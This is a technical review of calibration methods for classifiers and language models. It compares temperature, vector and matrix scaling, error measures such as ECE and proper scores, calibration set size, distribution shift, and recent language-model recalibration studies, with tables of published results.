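A larger test set does not by itself make estimates of calibration error reliable. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, restate a theorem about two-class classifiers whose outputs cover some interval around a probability $c$. For any method of estimating the squared calibration error, there is a distribution of data on which its average estimate is wrong by at least $c(1-c)/2$, however large the test set. At $c = 0.5$ that is 0.125. This happens because the true rate of the positive class could jump up and down between almost identical outputs, and no finite sample can rule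 this out. Estimation is possible if the true rate changes smoothly.

### Winning on the top class and losing on the rest

Top-class ECE ignores how a classifier divides the remaining probability among the other classes. Suppose the true probabilities for a group of photographs are 0.70 for cat, 0.05 for dog and 0.25 for fox. One calibrator gives 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and another gives 0.68, 0.06 and 0.26. The first has no top-class error and the second is off by 2 points, but the first has a Brier score 0.045 above the best possible, compared with 0.0006 for the second. Temperature scaling can easily behave like the first calibrator, as it did on CIFAR-10, where its errors on individual classes cancelled in the pooled measure.

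The image benchmark in *CalArena* shows this effect on a larger scale. These are the ranks among 20 entrants over its 20 multi-class experiments:

| Calibrator | Brier score | Log loss | Top-class ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured matrix scaling | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Structured vector scaling | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Temperature scaling | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Vector scaling, no penalty | 2 | 9 | 5 |
| Matrix scaling, no penalty | 20 | 20 | 20 |

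Unpenalised vector scaling and temperature scaling are practically tied on top-class ECE, with improvements of 8.52 and 8.58 points. Vector scaling is clearly ahead on Brier score, partly because it corrects some predictions, but behind on log loss. A researcher could therefore present either method as the winner by choosing the measure. Structured matrix scaling ranks first and unpenalised matrix scaling ranks last on all three measures.

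### Proposals for a fair comparison

Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, showed that even ECE and accuracy together can be misleading. They took a vision transformer trained on ImageNet and measured its accuracy on 10,000 calibration images. They then gave every prediction that accuracy as its confidence and divided the remaining probability equally among the other classes. On the 40,000 test images the results were:

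| | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | 85.1% | 9.42% | 0.65 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.1% | 2.59% | 0.57 | 0.220 |
| Same confidence for every prediction | 85.1% | 0.18% | 1.45 | 0.275 |

The constant confidence scores far better than temperature scaling on ECE and loses no accuracy, but it cannot separate safe predictions from doubtful ones. Log loss and the Brier score reveal this problem. SmoothECE, which replaces the bins with a smooth curve, does not, since it gives the constant the same 0.18%. Smoothing makes the estimate less dependent on bin boundaries, but the measure still leaves out refinement. Berta and colleagues add that smooth estimators take a lot of computation on a large benchmark and may be biased towards smooth calibrators, much as binned ECE is towards binning.

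For two-class problems, a theorem by Kängsepp and colleagues supports comparing calibrators by their improvement in a proper score. If two calibrators correct the same output, the difference between their expected scores equals the difference between their distances from the true correction. Suppose that inputs with a certain output are positive 80% of the time, and that one calibrator maps that output to 0.70 and another maps it to 0.75. Their expected Brier scores are 0.1700 and 0.1625. The difference, 0.0075, equals the difference between their squared errors, 0.0100 and 0.0025. An engineer can estimate this difference from test labels without knowing the true rate.

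The main objection to proper scores is that they give a single total, which does not show what improved. If the true probabilities are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, forecasts of (0.60, 0.25, 0.15) and (0.70, 0.29, 0.01) are almost equally far from them by the Brier score, at 0.015 and 0.016. But the first is wrong by 10 points about the top class and the second is exactly right, so someone who uses only the top prediction and its confidence should prefer the second. Berta and colleagues accept that their rankings could change for top-class calibration. An improvement of 0.0036 in Brier score is also harder to interpret than a finding that confidence exceeds accuracy by 5 points.

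Proper scores can also disagree with each other, so an engineer still has to decide how heavily to penalize confident mistakes. On ImageNet, ensemble temperature scaling beat plain temperature scaling on the Brier score but improved log loss by 0.026, compared with 0.040 for plain temperature scaling.

Chidambaram and Ge recommend choosing the score first and reporting it with its corresponding calibration error, which for the Brier score is the average squared gap between stated and true probabilities. The absolute gap in ordinary ECE does not correspond to any score in the family they study, which includes log loss and the Brier score. They also warn against computing the score only on whether the top prediction was right. With 100 classes, a classifier that is always wrong with a confidence of 1.1% gets an almost perfect Brier score of 0.0001 when scored this way, but about 0.99 when scored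 over all the classes.

Their proposed diagram plots accuracy against confidence, with a band around the curve whose width is the part of the full score that top-class miscalibration does not explain. A classifier that always gives the same confidence appears as a single point with a very wide band. The band still combines poor separation of the classes with miscalibration of the lower-ranked classes, because full calibration error is too hard to estimate with many classes. They proved that top-class calibration error is never larger than full calibration error, so a high top-class error proves that a classifier is miscalibrated, but a classifier with a low one may still be miscalibrated.

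For two classes, Chatterjee and Barber propose a measure that needs no bins. They sort the test examples by predicted probability and compute

$$\frac{1}{n_{\text{test}}}\sum_{i}\,(Y_i - Z_i)(Y_{i+1} - Z_{i+1})$$

where $Z_i$ is the predicted probability of the $i$-th example in the sorted list and $Y_i$ is 1 if it is positive and 0 if not. If every prediction is 0.1 too high, each bracket averages −0.1 and the products average 0.01, which is the true squared error. If the predictions are calibrated, the products average zero, so chance does not push the result up as it does with binned ECE. On average the measure never exceeds the true squared error, and for a smooth true correction the shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/n_{\text{test}}$. But a forecaster who always states the overall rate of positives also scores zero on average, so anyone who compares calibrators this way still needs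 a proper score.

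## Studies of the held-out set: its size, reuse and mismatch

A calibrator learns only from its calibration set, which can be unsuitable because it is too small, because the engineer has already used it to choose the classifier, or because it differs from the data the classifier is used on.

### How many examples a calibrator needs

In *Mix-n-Match*, Zhang and colleagues argue that a calibrator should leave accuracy unchanged, correct complicated errors and work with few examples, and that no earlier method did all three. According to the survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), they designed the three-part mix to make temperature scaling more flexible while still leaving accuracy unchanged and needing few examples.

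Tomani and colleagues tested this by shrinking the calibration set. They fitted several calibrators to five ImageNet networks, using between 10% and 100% of 12,500 images, and published every ECE relative to that of their own method, which computes a temperature for each prediction. The table below shows their figures divided by those for plain temperature scaling at the same set size, so an entry of 0.5 means half the ECE of temperature scaling. The entries are approximate because the published figures are averages over the five networks.

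| Calibration images | Three-part mix (3 parameters) | Temperature per prediction (91 parameters) | Isotonic, one shared curve | Isotonic, one-versus-rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | 0.56 | 1.41 | 1.17 | 9.6 |
| 2,500 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 1.24 | 5.6 |
| 5,000 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 1.17 | 3.7 |
| 7,500 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 1.13 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 1.16 | 2.8 |
| 12,500 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 1.15 | 2.5 |

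The three-part mix had about half the ECE of temperature scaling at every size, so its two extra parameters did almost no harm even with 1,250 images. The 91-parameter network did about as well as the mix with 2,500 images or more but worse than temperature scaling with 1,250. Its added log loss, estimated by the $p/(2n)$ rule, is about 0.036 at that size and 0.004 with the full set. Tomani and colleagues used the same training settings at every size, and a regularization penalty or earlier stopping might have improved the network's result with 1,250 images.

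The two isotonic methods are equally flexible in form, but only the one-versus-rest version gets worse relative to temperature scaling as the held-out set shrinks. It fits a separate curve for each of the 1,000 classes, so with 1,250 images each curve has about one positive example. The other method fits a single curve to the probabilities of all the classes together. The one-versus-rest version also lowered accuracy substantially as the set shrank.

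The older advice that isotonic regression needs about 1,000 examples does not carry over to problems with many classes. It probably comes from a 2005 study by Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana, which compared isotonic regression with Platt scaling on two-class problems with calibration sets of increasing size. Platt scaling did better on small sets, and isotonic regression did as well or better from roughly 1,000 examples. Reaching that threshold does not guarantee good results even on tabular data. In their early-stopping paper, Berta and colleagues found that isotonic regression did considerably worse than temperature scaling, although they had smoothed it to avoid probabilities of zero. Their validation sets ranged from about 160 to 16,000 examples, and some of the problems had more than two classes.

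In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) fitted four calibrators to ImageNet classifiers, using a tenth of the ImageNet validation images. The shared isotonic curve and a spline beat temperature scaling and the three-part mix. On four medical image collections, however, temperature scaling and the mix were the most reliable. A shortage of data would explain this for the smallest collection (780 ultrasound images) but hardly for the largest (109,309 retinal scans). The medical tasks also have only two to seven classes, and the study does not separate the possible causes.

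### When the calibration set contains no mistakes

When the classifier gets every calibration example right, the best temperature is zero. Mattei and Loureiro proved this using the slope of the log loss with respect to $\beta = 1/T$. For one example, the slope is the average logit, weighted by the temperature-scaled probabilities, minus the logit of the true class. For logits (4, 2, 1) and $\beta = 1$, the average is 3.65. If the first class is the true one, the slope is 3.65 − 4 = −0.35, so a larger $\beta$ lowers the loss. In every correctly classified example, the true class has the highest logit, which is above the average, so the slope is always negative, although it approaches zero as $\beta$ grows.

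If the second class is the true one, the slope is 3.65 − 2 = 1.65, and it rises towards 2 as $\beta$ grows. One mistake therefore outweighs any number of correct predictions once $\beta$ is large enough, so the best temperature is above zero. But with only one or two mistakes in the set, the temperature depends heavily on which mistakes they are.

A temperature of zero usually results from a held-out set that is too small, though it would be correct if the inputs determined the class and the classifier had learned the rule perfectly.

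Mattei and Loureiro suggest banning temperatures below 1, which suits overconfident networks but would prevent the correction that some recent networks need. Hekler and colleagues found that ConvNeXt, a convolutional network pretrained on a large image collection, was underconfident on ImageNet. Temperature scaling cut its ECE from 9.4% to 1.6%, and correcting underconfidence requires a temperature below 1.

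The other remedy is Laplace smoothing, which mixes the predictions with the uniform distribution, as structured matrix scaling also does. Suppose a ten-class classifier with a true accuracy of 95% makes no mistakes on 50 calibration examples. The fitted temperature goes to zero, but smoothing gives the uniform distribution a weight of 1/51, so the predicted class gets a probability of 0.982 and every other class gets 0.002. A mistake then has a log loss of 6.2, and the average log loss on new data is 0.33, compared with 0.31 if every prediction had the correct confidence of 0.95. Smoothing therefore removes nearly all of the excess loss.

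Berta and colleagues report a small average benefit from smoothing in their early-stopping experiments. In the later tabular experiments, smoothing improved log loss but not the Brier score, as expected if the problem comes from a few extreme predictions.

### Using the same examples twice

Engineers often use a single validation set to decide when to stop training, choose the classifier's settings and fit the calibrator. Choosing the classifier that does best on this set biases the calibration, because its accuracy there tends to be higher than its true accuracy. Suppose 30 candidate classifiers all have a true accuracy of 95%. On 500 validation examples, their measured accuracies would have a standard deviation of about one percentage point, and the best would score about 97% if their errors were independent. The calibrator would then be fitted to data with 3% errors instead of 5%, which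 would leave the chosen classifier overconfident. With 5,000 examples, the best would score about 95.6%. Real candidates make many of the same mistakes, so the true bias is smaller.

Berta and colleagues recommend reusing the set all the same, and even more often than usual. They call their procedure "refine, then calibrate":

1. After every pass through the training data, fit a temperature on the validation set and record the validation log loss that remains.
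2. Keep the version of the network for which this remaining loss is lowest.
3. Use the temperature fitted to that version for the final predictions.

Ordinary early stopping uses the uncorrected validation loss, which also rises when the network becomes overconfident. Temperature scaling can remove that overconfidence afterwards, so early stopping often ends training while the network is still getting better at separating the classes. The validation loss after temperature scaling estimates refinement error, the part of the loss that no calibrator can remove.

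The researchers tested this by training two networks ten times each on three image data sets, holding out 10% of the training images. All the figures below are log losses on test images after temperature scaling, so the columns differ only in how they chose which version of each network to keep.

| Network and data | Uncorrected log loss | Accuracy | Log loss after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
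| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.155 | 0.154 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.122 | 0.120 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 1.001 | 0.983 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.791 | 0.771 |

The choice of stopping rule made almost no difference on SVHN, but on CIFAR-100 the new rule gained about 0.03 over the usual one. That is at least as much as structured matrix scaling gained over temperature scaling on the four deep CIFAR-100 networks (0.006 to 0.027), although the networks were not the same. Changing the stopping rule may therefore help more than changing the number of parameters in the calibrator.

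The gain depends on the size of the validation set. Across 196 tabular data sets, it became clear only from about 10,000 examples in total, with 1,600 of them used for validation. Results on smaller data sets were noisy, and Berta and colleagues warn that their rule can overfit there.

They also checked whether fitting and scoring the temperature on the same examples does harm, by comparing it with five-fold cross-validation on the validation set. Cross-validation did no better. That makes sense because fitting $p$ parameters on $n$ examples makes the loss on those examples too low by about $p/n$, which is only 0.0006 for one parameter and 1,600 examples. For unpenalised matrix scaling with ten classes, the figure would be about 0.06. Much of this bias would be common to all the versions being compared, but any difference in bias could change which one is chosen. The evidence for reuse therefore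 covers only temperature scaling.

Cross-fitting removes the need for a separate calibration set. In scikit-learn's implementation, the engineer splits the training data into, say, five parts and trains the classifier five times, leaving out a different part each time. Every example then has a prediction from a classifier that never saw it, and the calibrator can learn from all of them. If the engineer then retrains the final classifier on all the data, the calibrated probabilities may be slightly underconfident, because the calibrator learned from classifiers trained on only 80% of the data. Berta and colleagues did not test their stopping rule with cross-fitting.

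Calibration error and refinement error also conflict in theory. For logistic regression with many features and a penalty on the weights, Berta and colleagues calculated that the penalty strength that minimizes calibration error generally differs from the one that minimizes refinement error. Choosing the strength that minimizes refinement error and then correcting the temperature lowered log loss by 2% in their main example and by up to 25% in others. The calculation assumes two equally common classes with normally distributed features and equal covariances, and under these assumptions one temperature removes all the calibration error.

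### Fitting on one distribution and predicting on another

A calibrator learns how wrong the classifier is on a particular kind of data. In 2020, *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* found that temperature scaling improved calibration on ordinary test images but not on images from a different distribution, as earlier work had also found.

 The same paper applied the temperature on top of a modified form of Mixup training, so the network was already better calibrated than most.

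Hekler and colleagues fitted calibrators on ordinary ImageNet images for three recent networks with extensive pretraining (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) and three older designs (ResNet, ViT and Swin). They tested the calibrators on 95 sets of artificially corrupted images, covering 19 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. They also tested on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of 10,000 images similar to ImageNet's, and ImageNet-A, 7,500 natural images chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them.

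Corruption lowers accuracy more than it lowers confidence. This made the older networks more overconfident, but the recent ones were underconfident on clean images, so their uncorrected ECE fell as the corruption became more severe. Calibrating on clean images removes the underconfidence that offset the effect of corruption. Suppose a classifier has 88% accuracy and 80% average confidence on clean images, and a calibrator raises the confidence to 88%. On blurred images, the accuracy drops to 70%. If the uncorrected confidence drops to 72%, it nearly matches the accuracy, while the corrected confidence might still be 80%.

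At the two highest severities, temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 1.8 and 3.4 points compared with no calibration, and the other three calibrators also made EVA's calibration worse. Calibrating hurt EVA even on ImageNet-V2. It also hurt ConvNeXt on ImageNet-A but helped it on ImageNet-V2, and it helped ResNet and ViT on both.

The advantage of the more flexible calibrators shrank as the shift grew. On ViT at the highest severity, temperature scaling and the three-part mix had lower ECE than the isotonic curve and the spline. The study did not test vector or matrix scaling, which learn a correction for each class.

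Newer results do include matrix scaling. Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026), in *Calibration in One Go*, trained ResNet-101 networks, fitted calibrators on held-out images and measured log loss on both ordinary and altered test images:

| Calibrator | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, corrupted | SVHN | SVHN, rotated | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 2.03 | 0.32 | 5.29 | 2.98 | 5.70 |
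| Temperature | 0.38 | 1.19 | 0.19 | 3.05 | 1.78 | 3.32 |
| Matrix | 0.28 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 2.14 | 19.10 | 29.62 |

Matrix scaling, apparently fitted without a regularization penalty, beat temperature scaling on the altered images wherever it had done so on the ordinary images, and it failed badly on both in the remaining cases. It had 10,100 parameters to fit on only 2,500 calibration images for CIFAR-100, compared with 110 parameters on 10,000 images for CIFAR-10.

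The lead over temperature scaling is probably too large, because that baseline looks badly fitted. Kalampalikis and colleagues used the original 2017 code, whose temperature search did not always converge in earlier versions. After temperature scaling, their CIFAR-100 network had an ECE of 18.9%, whereas other studies usually get below 5%. Even so, these results give no sign that a flexible calibrator with enough data suffers more from corrupted images than a single temperature does.

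The calibration set can also differ from the population in how common the classes are. Suppose a two-class classifier is well calibrated for a population in which 10% of cases are positive, and an engineer builds a calibration set with equal numbers of each class. In that set, the true log-odds at every output are higher by $\log 9$, or about 2.2. Platt scaling learns this increase as an offset, which turns a correct probability of 0.10 into 0.50 when the classifier is used on the population. Temperature scaling has no offset, although its temperature will be distorted too. If the calibration set reflects the population and the classifier's training set did not, an offset is exactly the correction needed.

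### Training the calibrator together with the classifier

Holding out data leaves fewer examples for training. *Calibration in One Go* proposes to avoid this by training the calibrator and the network together, on the same examples and with the same log loss. The paper describes this as a game in which the calibrator leads and the network responds. In practice, the only change from ordinary training is that the calibrator's learning rate is lower than the network's, by a factor of 5 to 100 in the main experiments.

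The calibrator can be a temperature, a matrix or the network's own final layer. The last option adds no parameters at all, and the engineer simply trains that layer more slowly than the rest. Neither a temperature nor a matrix lets the network express anything new, because either one could be absorbed into the weights of the final layer. Any benefit must therefore come from the course that training takes. These are the averages over five runs of ResNet-101:

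| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 log loss | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 90.5% | 0.64 | 65.0% | 2.98 |
| Temperature, fitted afterwards | 90.5% | 0.38 | 65.0% | 1.78 |
| Matrix, fitted afterwards | 90.7% | 0.28 | 46.4% | 19.10 |
| Temperature, trained jointly | 89.5% | 0.40 | 67.6% | 1.30 |
| Matrix, trained jointly | 89.3% | 0.41 | 67.7% | 1.93 |
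| Final layer, trained jointly | 89.9% | 0.38 | 70.5% | 1.08 |

Joint training did best on CIFAR-100, where the version without extra parameters beat the other two. The jointly trained matrix did not collapse, but its log loss varied widely between runs (standard deviation 0.95). On CIFAR-10, a matrix fitted after training was clearly better than any joint method, and on SVHN it tied with them at 0.16. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the jointly trained final layer had a log loss of 1.57, worse than temperature scaling (1.19) and matrix scaling (0.84).

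Kalampalikis and colleagues also trained one network to predict 40 yes/no attributes of faces, where the usual approach is to fit 40 separate calibrators. Training the final layer slowly gave an average log loss of 0.21, against 0.23 without calibration and 0.24 with separate temperatures. Fitting one temperature per attribute should rarely increase log loss, which is another reason to suspect the temperature scaling baseline.

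The CIFAR-100 gains do not measure calibration alone. The jointly trained network was 5 points more accurate, so it separated the classes better, and its ECE was still 8%. The training schedules also differed. In the joint runs, the learning rate fell tenfold every ten epochs, so learning had practically ended after 50 of the 300 epochs. The paper describes this schedule only for those runs. Kalampalikis and colleagues also tuned the joint method's learning rates for each data set, while the ordinary networks used a single fixed rate. Some of the advantage may therefore come from stopping the network before it became overconfident, as good early stopping would.

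The method still uses some held-out data. Kalampalikis and colleagues used the validation images to choose the learning rates and which version of each network to keep. Joint training saves only the separate fit afterwards, and an engineer who already has a validation set can fit a temperature on it with almost no extra work.

The paper cites structured matrix scaling as a remedy for overfitting but does not compare against it. Its matrix scaling baseline on CIFAR-100 used half as many calibration images as the unpenalised version that failed in Berta and colleagues' experiments. It is therefore still unknown whether joint training would beat a penalised calibrator fitted to the same network.

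## Recalibrating language models

A language model is a classifier whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, which are words and pieces of words. Llama 2, a family of open models from 2023, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Vector scaling would need 64,000 parameters for it and matrix scaling about a billion, which *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls computationally infeasible.

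Mattei and Loureiro distinguish next-token calibration from semantic calibration, which concerns whether a model's confidence in its answers matches how often they are right. Models do fairly well on both after pretraining. Calibration gets worse with chain-of-thought reasoning and with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer.

### Back to a few classes, or one number

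For multiple-choice questions, the engineer applies the softmax only to the logits of the tokens A, B, C and D at the end of the prompt. With four classes instead of the whole vocabulary, matrix scaling has only 20 parameters.

Free-form answers have no fixed list of classes, so the usual target is a single probability that the answer is right. The engineer can ask the model to state this probability, or ask it whether its own answer is correct and use the probability of "yes". *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) shows how to apply temperature scaling to a stated probability $s$:

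$$s_T = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{s}{1-s}\right)$$

At $T = 2$, temperature scaling changes a stated confidence of 0.90 to 0.75. It keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so it cannot help a system decide which questions to leave unanswered.

### Matrix scaling on four-option questions

Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, fitted matrix scaling to three versions of the open model Qwen3-8B: the original, one with extra training on ordinary trivia questions, and one with training that rewarded it for agreeing with wrong answers. The data were 1,000 four-option exam questions from MMLU, with 200 used for calibration and 800 for testing. Matrix scaling lowered ECE by 40% to 64% and raised accuracy by 1.5 to 3.0 points.

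Sahoo then varied the size of the calibration set and tested on the remaining questions. These are the ECEs after matrix scaling for the two fine-tuned versions:

| Calibration questions | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on trivia | 0.108 | 0.046 | 0.043 | 0.037 | 0.051 | 0.046 | 0.040 |
| Trained to agree | 0.077 | 0.052 | 0.050 | 0.042 | 0.065 | 0.064 | 0.066 |

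With 50 questions, the trivia version was no better calibrated than without any correction (about 0.10). The original model's fitted weights were also at least three times as far from their defaults as with 200 questions. Both are signs of overfitting. Matrix scaling with four classes has 15 free parameters, so by the $p/(2n)$ rule, overfitting should add about 0.15 to the log loss with 50 examples and 0.04 with 200. The penalty's coefficient, 0.0001, was too small to prevent this. Structured matrix scaling would use 0.24 for the off-diagonal weights with 50 examples, more than 2,000 times as much.

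The curve for the version trained to agree rises again after 200 questions. Sahoo attributes this to the test set shrinking from 800 questions to 500, which is plausible. By a rough calculation, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.04 on 800 questions with Sahoo's bins and about 0.05 on 500, with random variation of about 0.01 either way. Most of the errors in the table are therefore close to the lowest this test could detect, so the sweep cannot show whether more than 200 questions would help.

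Sahoo did not try temperature scaling, so the study does not show how much of the improvement needed a matrix. A temperature could not have produced the gain in accuracy, but 3 points on 800 questions is a net gain of only 24 correct answers, on one split of the data. Other recent studies test temperature scaling but not a matrix. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) and *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) use temperature scaling and isotonic regression as their standard calibrators, and *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) adds Platt scaling and beta calibration. None of these studies compares a well-penalised matrix with a single temperature on the same multiple-choice questions, which would bear most directly on the dispute.

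### Why internal features can help

A calibrator that uses only a network's outputs cannot lower refinement error, but one that also uses the network's internal features can, because it can distinguish between questions that get the same output.

Part of refinement error comes from giving the same score to inputs with different true probabilities. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) call this part the grouping loss in *Beyond calibration*. If half the cases have a 0.9 chance and half a 0.1 chance, a forecaster who always says 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25, of which 0.16 is grouping loss. A calibrator that recognised the two groups would remove that loss.

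Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, found this pattern when they asked Mistral-7B, an open model, for the birth dates of 5,000 people. Its confidence scores were close to its accuracy overall and satisfactory for questions about Americans and French people, but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. To correct this, Chen and colleagues fitted a decision tree to the model's internal features and calibrated each of the resulting groups separately.

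The possible gain may be modest, though. For the same model and confidence method, the estimated Brier score on birth dates was 0.114, of which 0.013 was calibration error and at least 0.002 was grouping loss. On questions about composers, the score was 0.242, of which 0.038 was calibration error and at least 0.010 was grouping loss. Both grouping losses are lower bounds, so the true values could be considerably larger.

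### Thermometer

Temperature scaling needs labelled examples, but people use language models on new tasks that have none. *Thermometer* (Shen, Das and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with a small neural network that takes the language model's last-layer features for a prompt and outputs a positive number. The average of these numbers over a task's unlabelled prompts is the temperature for that task. Shen and colleagues trained the network on many labelled tasks by minimising log loss, with a penalty that pulls the temperatures towards 1.

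They tested it on tasks that it had not seen in training. For MMLU, for example, they trained on 56 subjects and tested on the remaining one, for each subject in turn. They compared it with two versions of plain temperature scaling, one fitted on the other tasks and one fitted on the labels of the test task itself. The second version has an unfair advantage, because its fit and its score use the same questions. These are the average ECEs:

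| Model and benchmark | Uncalibrated | Temperature from other tasks | Thermometer | Temperature from the test task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat 7B, MMLU | 0.260 | 0.119 | 0.078 | 0.062 |
| Llama-2-Chat 7B, BIG-bench | 0.233 | 0.087 | 0.090 | 0.044 |
| Llama-2-Chat 7B, free-form questions | 0.127 | 0.071 | 0.065 | 0.029 |
| FLAN-T5-XL, MMLU | 0.181 | 0.093 | 0.080 | 0.063 |
| FLAN-T5-XL, BIG-bench | 0.192 | 0.121 | 0.078 | 0.043 |

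Thermometer did better than a fixed, borrowed temperature in four of the five comparisons, but most of the improvement came from using any sensible temperature. On MMLU with Llama, the log loss was 1.760 without calibration, 1.253 with the borrowed temperature and 1.220 with Thermometer, so the borrowed temperature achieved 94% of Thermometer's improvement.

On MMLU, plain temperature scaling did better than Thermometer, which uses an extra network, once it had about 30 labelled questions from the task. The $p/(2n)$ rule gives nearly the same number, because Thermometer's log loss was 0.015 above that of the best temperature for each task, and fitting one parameter to 33 examples adds 0.015.

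Thermometer uses one temperature for each task, so it cannot lower refinement error within a task. Shen and colleagues also tried a separate temperature for each question, which can lower it, but found this slightly but consistently worse. Averaging over a task apparently removes more noise than useful information. Calibration improved sharply as the number of training tasks rose from five to ten, and more slowly after that. A purely linear version transferred less well to new tasks, with an ECE of 0.102.

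### A temperature for every token

Adaptive temperature scaling, from Xie and colleagues, also uses the last hidden state, but it computes a new temperature for every token. The calibrator is a full transformer layer, the building block of the language model itself. Like the parameterised temperature scaling of Tomani and colleagues, it never changes the order of the classes. Xie and colleagues fitted it on general instructions with high-quality answers and tested it on three unrelated benchmarks. Here are some of the ECEs:

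| Model and test | Uncalibrated | Temperature | Vector | Temperature per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat 7B, MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.324 | 0.125 |
| Llama-2-Chat 7B, TriviaQA | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.211 | 0.069 |
| Llama-2-Chat 7B, TruthfulQA | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.499 | 0.197 |
| Llama-2-Chat 13B, TriviaQA | 0.150 | 0.065 | 0.120 | 0.061 |

The comparison with a single temperature in the first three rows, where the advantage looks very large, is not quite fair. Xie and colleagues fitted the single temperature by log loss over all the tokens of the calibration text, few of which carry the answer. Shen and colleagues fitted a single temperature on other exam questions and got an ECE of 0.119 on MMLU with the same 7B model, although they averaged over subjects, whereas Xie and colleagues pooled them.

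The two methods in the table also used different losses. For the adaptive version, Xie and colleagues replaced log loss with one that pushes the probabilities towards uniform wherever the model's top token is wrong. With two more common losses, the same calibrator had ECEs of 0.149 and 0.226 on MMLU, so the choice of loss accounts for part of the gain. They also seem to have used the test benchmarks themselves to judge how strong this push should be. In the last row of the table, the adaptive version has a slightly lower ECE than a single temperature but a worse Brier score (0.200 against 0.185).

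### One temperature against many in 2026

Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, reached the opposite conclusion. They fitted each calibrator on about 60,000 questions and tested it on 2,000 others from the same data set, so the tasks were familiar. To measure confidence in a free-form answer, they drew ten answers from the model and grouped those with the same meaning. In the simplest version, the confidence is the share of the ten that fall in the largest group. These are the calibration errors for Qwen-2.5-7B, computed like ECE but with equal-count bins:

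| Data | Fixed temperature (better of 0.5 and 1) | One fitted temperature | Vector | Temperature per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.165 | 0.080 | 0.170 | 0.204 |
| Natural Questions | 0.319 | 0.155 | 0.314 | 0.315 |

On a third data set, SQuAD, the model was already well calibrated and the fitted temperature made it slightly worse.

In language models, a temperature can also improve the ranking of answers. Lamb and colleagues apply it to each token before sampling the answers, so it changes which answers the model gives and how often they agree. On TriviaQA, the chance that the resulting uncertainty score rates a right answer as less uncertain than a wrong one rose from 0.834 with the better fixed temperature to 0.853.

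Lamb and colleagues argue that the per-token version overfits to filler words. Its training loss was often close to zero, while the single temperature had a higher training loss but gave better answers. Their account makes sense because no temperature can raise the true token's probability above one half if it is not the model's first choice. Each such token has a log loss of at least 0.69, so an average near zero means that the model already predicted almost all of the calibration tokens correctly. Unlike the overfitting with 50 exam questions, this happened with plenty of data. The calibrator was fitted mostly to easy tokens, where confidence lowers the loss, but was tested on whether the answers were right.

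The result for vector scaling is weaker evidence. On both data sets, it scored almost the same as the uncorrected model at a fixed temperature. Its learning rate was also a tenth of the one used for the single temperature. The fit may have hardly moved from its starting point, in which case it could not have overfitted.

### Learning from the examples in the prompt

The most recent design, CalibFormer, treats the solved examples that users often put in a prompt as a very small calibration set (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026, *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*). It is a transformer with 610,000 parameters and uses none of the language model's internal features. For each example in the prompt, it takes the language model's two highest probabilities, whether the language model got the previous example right, and two measures of how much probability the previous true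 answer received. From this sequence it predicts the probability that the next answer is right.

Dhar and colleagues trained it on three language models and ten tasks, then tested it on other models and other tasks. The baseline is a temperature fitted separately to the examples in each prompt, by the better of two procedures:

| Model | Uncalibrated ECE | Temperature from the prompt | CalibFormer |
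|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 25.7% | 9.1% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.2% | 7.3% | 4.9% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 20.9% | 7.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.2% | 6.7% | 4.5% |

CalibFormer has far more parameters than temperature scaling, but it does better here because it has more data. It learned its parameters beforehand from many tasks, while the temperature is fitted on a handful of examples. Fitting even one parameter on ten examples adds about 0.05 to the log loss. The comparison does not show how well a temperature fitted on a few hundred labelled questions from the task would do. A much simpler logistic regression on summaries of the same information had an average ECE of 5.7%, compared with 5.4% for CalibFormer.

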